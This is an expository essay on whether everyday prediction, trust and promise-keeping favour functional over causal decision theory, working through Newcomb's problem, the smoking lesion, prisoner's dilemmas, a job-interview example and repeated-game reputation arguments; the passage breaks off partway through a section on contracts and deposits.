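# Everyday prediction and promise-keeping as an argument for functional over causal decision theory

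## What do causal and functional decision theory tell a person to do?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular version among specialists, a person should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. According to functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, a person should choose as if they were settling the output of their own decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other people's predictions of it.

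Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) agree about most choices. They can disagree when somebody has predicted what a person will do and has already acted on the prediction. Some writers argue that this happens all the time, since employers and lenders act on forecasts of conduct, and people keep promises after they have received what the promise was for. They conclude that ordinary practice follows FDT and conflicts with CDT. Most of the theory needed to judge this argument grew out of a puzzle about two boxes.

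### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the person performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing has a value of 100 to her and the effort of studying has a value of −10. Her chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 30% if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should study.

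But the student might talk herself out of studying by reasoning that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort either way, so she may as well go out. This is dominance reasoning, which means choosing an act because it is better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. It fails here because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act makes no difference to which state obtains, and CDT and FDT differ on what "makes no difference" should mean.

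### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the central puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A person stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the person and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

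| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxers then average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxers average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The predictor can be far less accurate than this and one-boxers will still earn more on average. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The first average is larger whenever R is above 0.5005 (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). At 60% accuracy, the averages are $600,000 and $401,000.

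The threshold depends on the stakes. If the sure box held a tenth of the big prize, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time. That threshold is still low, which is one reason people compare the puzzle with ordinary life, where no one predicts with 99% accuracy.

### The case for taking both boxes

Many philosophers take both boxes, even though the averages seem to decisively favor taking only the opaque one. They argue that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing the person does now will change that. If it is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would hope that the person takes both, whatever it contained, and it would be odd to refuse advice that a fully informed well-wisher is certain to give. The student's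 version of this reasoning failed because studying affects the exam result, whereas the choice here has no effect on the contents of the box.

Two-boxers also reply that the averages of $990,000 and $11,000 compare people who mostly faced a full box with people who mostly faced an empty one. Whether the box was full or empty, people who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than people who took one. Two-boxers say one-boxers do better on average because the predictor rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can even agree that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box. The theorist would still consider one-boxing a mistake once the boxes are set.

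CDT turns this reasoning into a rule:

**CDT:** value of an act = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | do(act)) × value of the outcome

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act directly in a model of what causes what, so that everything the act causes changes and everything else stays the same. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes this as deleting the equation that normally determines a variable and replacing it with a constant. In Newcomb's problem, the act does not affect what is in the box, so the probability that the box is full is some number p whatever the person does. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is more for every p.

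Philosophers worked out several versions of causal decision theory, largely in response to Nozick. Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a 1972 letter, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and David Lewis gave their own versions in 1980 and 1981.

Neal defends two-boxing except when the predictor works by simulating a person's thoughts in such detail that the simulation is conscious. Someone deciding in front of the boxes then cannot tell whether he is the original or the simulation, and if he is the simulation, his choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. Neal argues that CDT recommends taking one box in that case.

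### Evidential decision theory and the smoking lesion

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the older rival of CDT, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. EDT's formula drops the "do" and uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act). Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing, but they differ on the smoking lesion problem. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes its carriers love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person choosing, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

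Someone who follows EDT in its simplest form refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But refusing doesn't remove a lesion, so the person gives up $1,000 without any benefit. Statisticians would call the lesion a confounder, because it causes both the behaviour and the disease. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking.

The two problems look alike because in each, a background fact settles whether the person gets the million, and the person then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the background facts differ, since the predictor's forecast comes from reasoning about what the person will choose and the lesion involves no such reasoning. They support this distinction by considering contracts offered in advance. A follower of CDT will sign a binding contract to take one box if it is offered before the predictor has made the forecast, because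 signing causes the predictor to fill the box. She will decline a binding contract not to smoke, because it does nothing for her health.

The lesion story has its own problems. It requires the person not to know her own desires, since a love of smoking would already be evidence that she has the lesion, and some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise philosophers to abandon the story, but it does show which correlations FDT is meant to ignore.

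### Subjunctive dependence and the rule of FDT

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. The displays match because both machines compute the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one instead.

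Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the displays subjunctive dependence. Two things are linked in this way when they depend on the same computation, so that both would differ if its output differed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good predictor is linked in this way to the person it predicts. The predictor models how the person decides, and the model and the person reach the same answer for the same reason. An imperfect model weakens the link but doesn't remove it.

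The rule of FDT is the rule of CDT with one substitution:

**FDT:** value of an act = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | do(procedure outputs act)) × value of the outcome

Under FDT, the person supposes that their decision procedure gives a particular output, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. In Newcomb's problem this includes the prediction. If the procedure outputs "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and the expected value is $990,000. If it outputs "two boxes", the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected value is $11,000. This reasoning does not require the choice to change the past. In the smoking lesion problem, the cancer does not depend on the output, so its probability is the same for either choice and the $1,000 decides the matter. When an act is linked to the world only through its effects, as with the student and her exam,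 CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same advice.

This also offers a reply to the argument from dominance. Two-boxers hold the prediction fixed and vary the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336. If one instead holds fixed the match between prediction and choice, switching to two boxes makes the person poorer, so each theory has its own notion of dominance.

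In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, she imagines a decision procedure that outputs "one box", which is possible. FDT's reply does show that dominance is not a neutral test between the theories, but the friend behind the glass still hopes the chooser will take both boxes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

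The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, puts two people in a position similar to that of the single chooser in Newcomb's problem. Each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do, and each cares only about their own score.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | you 0, other 5 |
| You defect | you 5, other 0 | 1 each |

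Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it is better either way. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Suppose the players are psychological twins, who reason alike and know it. They sit in separate rooms, so neither choice affects the other. Twins who follow CDT still defect, and each gets 1. A follower of FDT reasons that both twins are running the same procedure, so she gets 3 if it outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect". She therefore cooperates. A follower of EDT also cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the opaque box.

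Like CDT, FDT tells a person to defect against a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with how that person decides. It does not recommend cooperation in general.

### What the theory leaves open

FDT reached its present form in two 2017 papers, one by Yudkowsky and Soares and the other, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Levinstein. It developed directly from Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory of 2009 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory of 2010. Schwarz points to earlier work by philosophers that came close to the idea, namely David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory.

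Functional decision theory has a large gap, which its inventors acknowledge. It requires a person to work out what would be true if her decision procedure gave a different output. But a procedure that outputs "one box" on a given input does so as a matter of mathematics, just as 6288 + 1048 comes to 7336. To suppose otherwise is to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and there is no agreed method for working out what would follow from one. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that a chart of what depends on what is already available. Soares and Levinstein add that the theory also needs an account of when two different procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

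Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, explains why this is more than a technicality. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. FDT recommends one-boxing, so the supposition that it recommends two-boxing is false, and it follows both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. It is also unclear what else should change along with the procedure's output, including whether its answers to other problems would change too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. That is true, but these abilities don't provide a method for settling cases in which two people's hunches differ.

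In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill uses the calculators to argue against FDT, which he calls a "promissory note". He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. It might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute exactly what the ordinary one does, with the minus sign meaning "positive" where it comes from. MacAskill holds that nothing in the machinery determines which description is right, so there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure.

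CDT needs a chart too, one that shows causes, but Pearl and others have shown how to draw it from observation and experiment. FDT has no comparable method. This matters little with an exact twin, where the right chart is obvious, but it matters more when one person judges another by rough signs.

Academic decision theorists mostly reject FDT, and MacAskill reports that as a community they do not take it seriously. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem and 39% favoured taking two. Among 48 decision theorists the split was 21% to 73%, according to *2020 philpapers survey results*, a breakdown posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The question did not mention FDT, and followers of EDT usually take one box too, so the 21% is best read as a rough ceiling on support for FDT among these specialists. Still, the *Journal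 of Philosophy* published a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which argues for FDT, in 2020.

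## How does being predicted by others become an argument against causal decision theory?

Newcomb's problem needs a predictor with an excellent record and a million dollars to give away, so a causal decision theorist may doubt that much depends on it. Some defenders of FDT answer that ordinary people play the predictor's part every day. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People leak information about how they will decide, through their faces, their manner and their habits.
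2. Other people pick up this information and act on it before the decision comes.
3. How well the decision turns out depends partly on what those other people did.
4. CDT treats what they did as fixed, because the decision does not cause it.
5. Therefore CDT gives bad advice about many ordinary choices, which people in fact handle well.

The first three premises describe social life and are hard to deny as generalities, and the fourth follows from CDT's formula. But the conclusion needs two further conditions. First, the leaked information must depend on the decision, so that someone who was going to decide differently would have leaked something different. Second, the act that is best when other people's conduct is held fixed must differ from the act that is best when their conduct varies with the decision. The second condition fails, for example, when a barista starts making a regular customer's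 usual coffee as he walks in. She has predicted him and acted on the prediction, but he should order the coffee he likes under both theories.

### From Lewis to Soares

The claim that such problems are common goes back to Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Lewis imagines two prisoners in separate rooms, each of whom can take or leave a thousand dollars. Each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand, so neither can affect whether they get their own million. As in the twins' dilemma, the other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction.

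Lewis argues that the replacement makes no difference. Nobody has to make the prediction in advance, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody has to make one at all if some process takes place whose outcome would justify a prediction, such as a replica of the chooser facing the same choice. The most readily available replica is another person. The replica can be a poor one, because the causal and evidential answers differ once the average estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is the 0.5005 given earlier.

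Lewis was replying to philosophers who refused to rely on intuitions about "goofball cases" unlike real decisions. Prisoner's dilemmas, he wrote, are "deplorably common in real life". But he drew no conclusion against CDT. He called taking the thousand "ratting" because he considered it rational, and he would have ratted no matter how alike the two prisoners were. He also noted that both ways of reasoning recommend ratting if the prisoners are too unlike each other, or if the thousand is worth too much compared with the million. Prisoner's dilemmas can therefore be common without the theories often disagreeing.

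Other writers have used Lewis's points against him. Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double in another half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. He said that he could "quasi-cause" the double's throw, and that this was as good as causing it for getting things done. He complained that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise state that Newcomb-like problems are common in practice, citing only Lewis. They add that people reason in the face of imperfect predictors when they make credible contracts and alliances or resist threats. Lewis's paper supports their claim about frequency, but they need something else to show that CDT handles these cases badly.

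Nate Soares gives the fullest version of the argument in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a 2014 essay on his blog, Minding Our Way. Soares points out that people form impressions of one another almost instantly, partly by reading small facial movements that the other person cannot control. They also seek out this kind of information, and seldom hire someone, take a roommate or make a business deal before "getting to know each other". These impressions are often wrong, since con men can seem trustworthy and honest shy people can seem shifty, but the argument requires only that they correlate with what people go on to do.

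Soares also describes two acquaintances who are unreliable, cannot hold down jobs and blame bad luck. Each believes he is taking the best available action whenever he lets someone down, and neither can be unreliable while seeming reliable. Soares thinks both would gain by becoming trustworthy. A causal decision theorist can agree, since becoming trustworthy would cause other people to treat them better. The theories can differ only about whether to let someone down on a particular occasion, after that person has decided how far to trust them.

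### The job interview

Soares's example is a job interview. The candidate arrives looking confident or shy, which disposes the interviewer for or against them, and then acts boldly or timidly. A confident-looking candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, however they act. A shy-looking candidate doesn't get it, and if they act boldly they also get laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10.

| | Candidate looked confident | Candidate looked shy |
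|---|---|---|
| Act boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Act timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

People look shy when they know they will be timid and confident when they know they will be bold.

Once the interview is under way, the candidate has already come across as either confident or shy. If the candidate came across as confident, acting boldly or timidly now makes no difference. If the candidate came across as shy, acting timidly saves $10. Timidity is therefore never worse than boldness and sometimes better. If p is the probability that the candidate came across as confident, then under CDT acting timidly is worth p × $100,000 and acting boldly is worth p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $10, which is less unless p is exactly 1. But a candidate who can foresee reasoning this way will arrive looking shy and go home with nothing.

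Soares makes demeanour a perfect guide to behaviour, which no interviewer has. Suppose instead that demeanour matches the later behaviour with probability q, for bold and timid candidates alike. Then the averages are:

- **Bold candidates:** q × $100,000 − (1 − q) × $10 = $100,010q − $10
- **Timid candidates:** (1 − q) × $100,000 = $100,000 − $100,000q

Bold candidates do better on average when 200,010q is greater than 100,010, or when q is above about 0.500025. At q = 0.6, they average $59,996 and timid candidates average $40,000. The interviewer only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss, because the salary is worth so much more than avoiding embarrassment.

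The low threshold doesn't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, even though it looks like strong evidence for boldness. A two-boxer will still reply that, among the candidates who looked shy, the timid ended up with $10 more. Making the story realistic shows that the disagreement doesn't require an uncanny predictor, but it doesn't answer that reply.

Soares also grants that a follower of CDT who knew about the interview beforehand would precommit to being bold, since that would cause a confident demeanour. He objects that the candidate would then have to use something other than causal reasoning in the interview itself. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, argues instead that people who have truly bound themselves no longer decide anything when the time comes, because they are carrying out a plan. A rational person might therefore take one box without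 ever having rationally decided to. On this view, boldness can be worth training for even if it would be a mistake for a candidate who is deciding freely in the interview.

The example also depends on why the candidate looks shy. If the cause is a bad night's sleep, and the candidate would have looked the same whatever they were going to do, FDT and CDT both imply that acting boldly would waste $10.

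### Three meanings of "predicting others"

People predict one another in several ways, and the argument is much weaker if it doesn't distinguish them. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note that an action might change what sort of person I think I am, which might in turn affect what I expect other people to think of me and what I expect of people who resemble me. Both of these expectations differ from everyday predictions of how someone will react.

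| What happens | Example | Can CDT and FDT disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| I forecast how others will respond to my act | A shopkeeper works out how many customers a higher price would drive away | No |
| Others forecast my act before I perform it | An interviewer judges whether a candidate will be bold | Yes |
| Others reason as I do | Psychological twins play a prisoner's dilemma | Yes |

When the shopkeeper raises the price and customers leave because of it, their leaving is an effect of the act. CDT therefore counts it in full and agrees with FDT, as in the case of the student and her exam. Most planning that involves other people works this way, including tact, salesmanship and much negotiation, so skill at forecasting other people's reactions doesn't show a need for FDT.

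The interviewer and twin cases are different because the candidate's behaviour doesn't cause the interviewer's first impression, and one twin's choice doesn't cause the other's. CDT therefore treats the first impression and the other twin's choice as fixed, while FDT may not.

One of Soares's own examples shows how easily the predictor and the predicted get confused. When he worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He met each of them in person and pitched the project a little differently, according to what he thought would appeal to them. He says that he "was putting them in Newcomblike scenarios", and the leads were indeed the ones being predicted. Soares was forecasting how they would respond to his pitch, as the shopkeeper does with customers, so CDT would have served him perfectly well.

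Even for the leads, it is not obvious that the theories differ. A lead who hears a tailored pitch can ask whether the project is any good, and under both theories she should usually approve it if it is. The theories could differ if she had a known weakness for flashy demonstrations and colleagues brought her those instead of sound projects. Under FDT, she might then have to turn down a project that was slightly worth approving, because being someone who approves such projects affects what people bring her. Soares doesn't develop a case like this. He acknowledges that most people don't worry about how others would have presented things if they had acted differently, and that in many situations the prediction doesn't affect the payoffs enough to matter. The Google story is good evidence that people act on forecasts of one another, but it isn't an example of CDT going wrong.

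### How often do the theories disagree?

How common Newcomb-like problems are depends partly on how broadly one defines them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Newcomblike decision problems*, defines them as scenarios in which a choice correlates with the outcome other than through the act's direct physical consequences. His examples include being predicted, dealing with someone very similar, and "people with different genes behave differently". The last example covers the smoking lesion, where CDT and FDT recommend the same choice. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, which uses the same definition, lists a case in which a parasite carried by cats may make people enjoy petting them. A person who wants to pet an uninfected kitten may already have the parasite, but petting the kitten won't give it to them. By the reasoning used for the lesion, both CDT and FDT recommend petting it. Counting Newcomb-like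 problems in this broad sense would therefore overstate how often CDT and FDT conflict.

Some philosophers deny that even CDT and EDT give different answers in realistic cases. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a possible example from theology. Calvinists believe that God settled long ago who is going to heaven, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among the chosen. Each temptation gives them a choice like Newcomb's. José Luis Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems. He argues that in real life people can find out most of what there is to know about the prediction before they act. A nervous candidate whose hands are shaking, for example, already has a good idea of how she has come across. People then learn nothing new from the act itself, so EDT recommends the causal answer, as CDT does.

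This is a serious objection to using everyday life as evidence for EDT. It is a weaker objection to using it as evidence for FDT, which can disagree with CDT even when the chooser knows what was predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend leaving the thousand dollars behind when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. Many people who like FDT's advice about the opaque box will find this much harder to accept.

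Arif Ahmed also rejects most supposedly realistic cases of Newcomb's problem, and admits only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's book in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, replies that a person faces Newcomb's problem as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice. He describes an experimenter who gives people a pill that blocks memory for a few minutes and offers them the two boxes on successive days. On the second day, the experimenter fills the opaque box according to what the person chose on the first. The experimenter needs no special skill at prediction, because a person's first choice is good evidence of what they will choose next. But the case requires a pill and an experimenter, so it supports the claim that such cases are possible, not Soares's claim that they are the norm.

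In the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems*, Briggs argues, contrary to Soares, that cases in which the decision rules give different answers are rare, and that people can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem's description. No one in this exchange has counted cases. Soares argues persuasively that people constantly form expectations of one another, but he doesn't estimate how often the other conditions also hold.

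How common these situations are matters because Schwarz describes a case in which the rewards are reversed. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million in the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. A one-boxing disposition is then a handicap, and Schwarz says that nobody can tell which disposition does better without knowing more about the world. A reader of his post, citing Soares's essay, replied that people who offer trust after judging someone's character are everywhere, while demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. That seems right about most people's lives, and it is the best use of Soares's claim. But it supports having a trustworthy disposition, which a causal decision theorist can also recommend.

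### Behaving as FDT recommends and reasoning as it does

Part of the argument's conclusion is that people handle these choices well. According to Soares, CDT leads to the trap of reasoning that the mean act is best "no matter what I signaled". He says people mostly avoid this trap because they value niceness for the sake of their reputations, and because their feelings of honour and fairness "alter the payoffs of the game". He accepts that these habits may have developed for repeated dealings in small tribes, but says they also work in one-shot interactions.

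This concession separates the claim that people behave as FDT recommends from the claim that they reason as it prescribes, by asking what would follow if their decision procedure gave a different output. Soares's examples support the first claim in some cases but give little support to the second, since someone who keeps her word out of honour may not have thought about predictions at all.

The difference matters because CDT is about how to pursue whatever one values, which can include honour as well as money. Suppose the job candidate takes pride in speaking up, and values that pride at $20. Acting boldly is now worth $100,020 if she looked confident and $10 if she looked shy, while acting timidly is still worth $100,000 and $0. Boldness is better in both cases, so CDT recommends it. The same is true for any amount of pride worth more than $10, so the interview is a weak test of how real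 candidates reason.

Schwarz makes this point about cooperation. He agrees that cases structured like the twins' dilemma "arguably come up a lot", but says that evolution could have dealt with them by changing what people care about. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose that each player values the other's score as much as her own. Cooperating then gives a combined score of 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other player defects. A follower of CDT with these values cooperates without considering whether the other player resembles her. Schwarz concedes that, in a world like this one, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

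Defenders of FDT can object that this changes the problem instead of solving it, since CDT still advises a selfish person in the original dilemma to defect. That is a fair point about which theory is correct, but the argument from everyday life appeals to people as they are, and few of them are purely selfish. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues for extending FDT to human problems and has it compete against rival theories in a simulation. The simulation can show which behaviour is most successful, but not which reasoning or feelings produce that behaviour in people.

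People may also cooperate for causal reasons that have nothing to do with kindness. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) models players who think others might detect their intentions. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switches to defecting, the other player will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c on average, and switching is worth (1 − α)βb, so she should cooperate whenever αβb is at least c.

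Suppose that cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $3, and that a follower of CDT puts β at 80% and α at 50%. Cooperating is then worth $1.40 to her, and defecting is worth $1.20. She would cooperate because she thinks that changing her mind would cause the other player to defect. If she thought nobody could see through her, defecting would be worth $2.40.

Experimenters often find that strangers cooperate in anonymous, one-shot games played over computers, where they can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring into the laboratory a belief from daily life that others can tell what they intend to do, though the belief is arguably out of place there. If so, players who cooperate only because of this belief should stop once they are convinced that nobody can tell, while players who cooperate on FDT's grounds, because they think the other person reasons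 as they do, would have no reason to stop.

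## How much of everyday prediction can causal decision theory explain?

A driver approaching a green light keeps her speed because she expects the drivers on the cross street to stop at their red one. Her life may depend on this prediction about strangers, and CDT can easily account for it. The other drivers stop because of their own light, whatever she does, so she can treat their stopping as a very probable fact about the world, like the road being dry.

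CDT can just as easily use forecasts of how people will respond to an act, since their responses are among the act's effects. Suppose someone selling an old bicycle, which she has no other use for, thinks a buyer is 90% likely to pay $200 and 50% likely to pay $300. Asking for $200 has an expected value of 0.9 × $200 = $180, and asking for $300 has an expected value of 0.5 × $300 = $150, so she asks for $200.

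Causal decision theorists can also explain a good deal of trust and promise-keeping, although these look harder for them to explain. They can appeal to later consequences, earlier commitments, and what people care about. Only the behaviour that these factors leave unexplained can count in favour of FDT.

### Reasoning backwards

People often have to predict how someone who sees their choice will respond. Game theorists solve such problems by first working out what the last person will do in each situation, and then what the earlier person should do given that.

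The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) takes an example from David Hume. Two farmers each need help with the harvest, and neither cares about the other. Ann's corn is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow, so Ben must decide whether to help Ann before she decides whether to help him. The scores are those of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Ann helps Ben tomorrow | Ann stays at home tomorrow |
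|---|---|---|
| Ben helps Ann today | 3 each | Ben 0, Ann 5 |
| Ben stays at home today | Ben 5, Ann 0 | 1 each |

If Ben has helped, Ann gets 3 by helping him and 5 by staying at home. If he hasn't, she gets 0 by helping and 1 by staying at home. So she will stay at home either way. Ben foresees this, so he expects 0 if he helps and 1 if he doesn't, and he stays at home too. Both lose their harvests, in Hume's words, "for want of mutual confidence and security". A car buyer who has to pay before the seller hands over the title is in Ben's position.

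The bleak result comes from the scores, not from causal reasoning itself. In another standard game, the stag hunt, each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3, or join the other in hunting a stag, which is worth 4 to each. Someone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Suppose one hunter has to do his part the day before the other does hers. Once he has done it, she gets 4 by doing her part and 3 by hunting a hare, so she will do her part. He can therefore safely go first. Two followers of CDT will cooperate here without a promise or further dealings.

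CDT therefore has trouble only when the last person to move would gain by letting the other down. But many people in Ann's position do help, and a causal decision theorist has to explain this by something the table leaves out.

### Reputation

One thing it leaves out is next year's harvest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two people play again and again and remember what happened. Let p be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose that Ben will cooperate until Ann defects, and will then defect for ever. Ann can compare two plans:

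- **Cooperate in every round:** 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p)
- **Defect now and from then on:** 5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, and so:

p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Ann should cooperate if the chance p of another round is at least one half. At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 to her and defecting is worth 9. At p = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth about 5.3.

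Few people retaliate for ever. A player who follows the milder strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against such a player, Ann could defect once for 5, get 0 in the next round as punishment, and then go back to cooperating. Steady cooperation is at least as good for her only if 3 + 3p is at least 5, so the milder punishment raises the minimum p needed to keep her cooperating to two-thirds.

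The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this reasoning as an explanation of why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities and tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. If people gossip, p covers future dealings with anyone who has heard what Ann did, so she may have reason to help Ben even if she will never see him again.

Laboratory experiments support the causal account. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with ones where chance decided whether play continued after each round. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism, by close to the amount the theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that where self-interested players could not sustain cooperation, it fell to a low level as players gained experience.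 *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2018) pooled data from many such experiments and again found that cooperation was more likely where self-interest could sustain it. People who cooperated because they thought the other player reasoned as they did would have cooperated even without the prospect of further rounds. But players may not think that strangers in a laboratory are much like them.

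Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Ben is going to defect in every round, Ann should defect too, however long the future is. The folk theorem implies that, with a long enough future, self-interested players can settle into a pattern with any amount of mutual cooperation, from none to all. CDT can explain why people go on cooperating once they expect it of each other, but not how they came to expect it.

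The same reasoning applies to the two boxes. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) argues that people should take both boxes if they will face the choice once, and one box if they will face it indefinitely often. Suppose the predictor expects people to repeat their last choice. Taking one box today then costs $1,000 and causes the predictor to put $1 million in the box next time, so it is worth doing if the chance of a next time is above 0.1%. The paper uses this contrast to explain why both answers appeal to people. Someone whose dealings are nearly always repeated might well feel drawn to one-boxing even in a problem that occurs only once.

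### A known last round

Reputation seems to give no reason to cooperate if both players know when their dealings will end. Suppose Ann and Ben know that they will share exactly ten harvests. In the tenth, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest.

The result is even starker in the centipede game. Two players take turns removing either one or two $1 bills from a stack, and the game ends when someone takes two or the stack runs out. With five bills, if both players always take one, they finish with $3 and $2. But a first player who reasons backward from the end of the game takes $2 immediately, which leaves the other player with nothing.

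Real players rarely do this. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. This need not count against CDT, because the backward argument assumes much more than CDT. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They must also remain certain after nine harvests in which the other player has done what the argument rules out. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if players think there is some chance of facing a tit-for-tat player, they can rationally cooperate until near the end. Cooperation also drops in the last few rounds, as we would expect if people were cooperating for the sake of the future.

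Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which transaction with someone will be their last. A shopkeeper will certainly sell to the same customer fewer than a trillion times, but this limit doesn't affect how either of them behaves, because neither knows which sale will be the last. A tourist having dinner on her last night abroad does know that she won't deal with the restaurant again, yet she may still leave a tip, and concern for her reputation doesn't explain this well.

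### Contracts, deposits and habits

When people have too few future dealings to keep them honest, they can precommit, which means taking a step now that causes them to act in a certain way later. Once Ben has helped Ann, she gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by helping him in return. Suppose that before the harvest she gives a neighbour a deposit worth 2.5, which she will lose if she doesn't help Ben. She would then get only 2.5 by staying at home, so she will help. Ben can foresee this, so he helps her today and they get 3 each.

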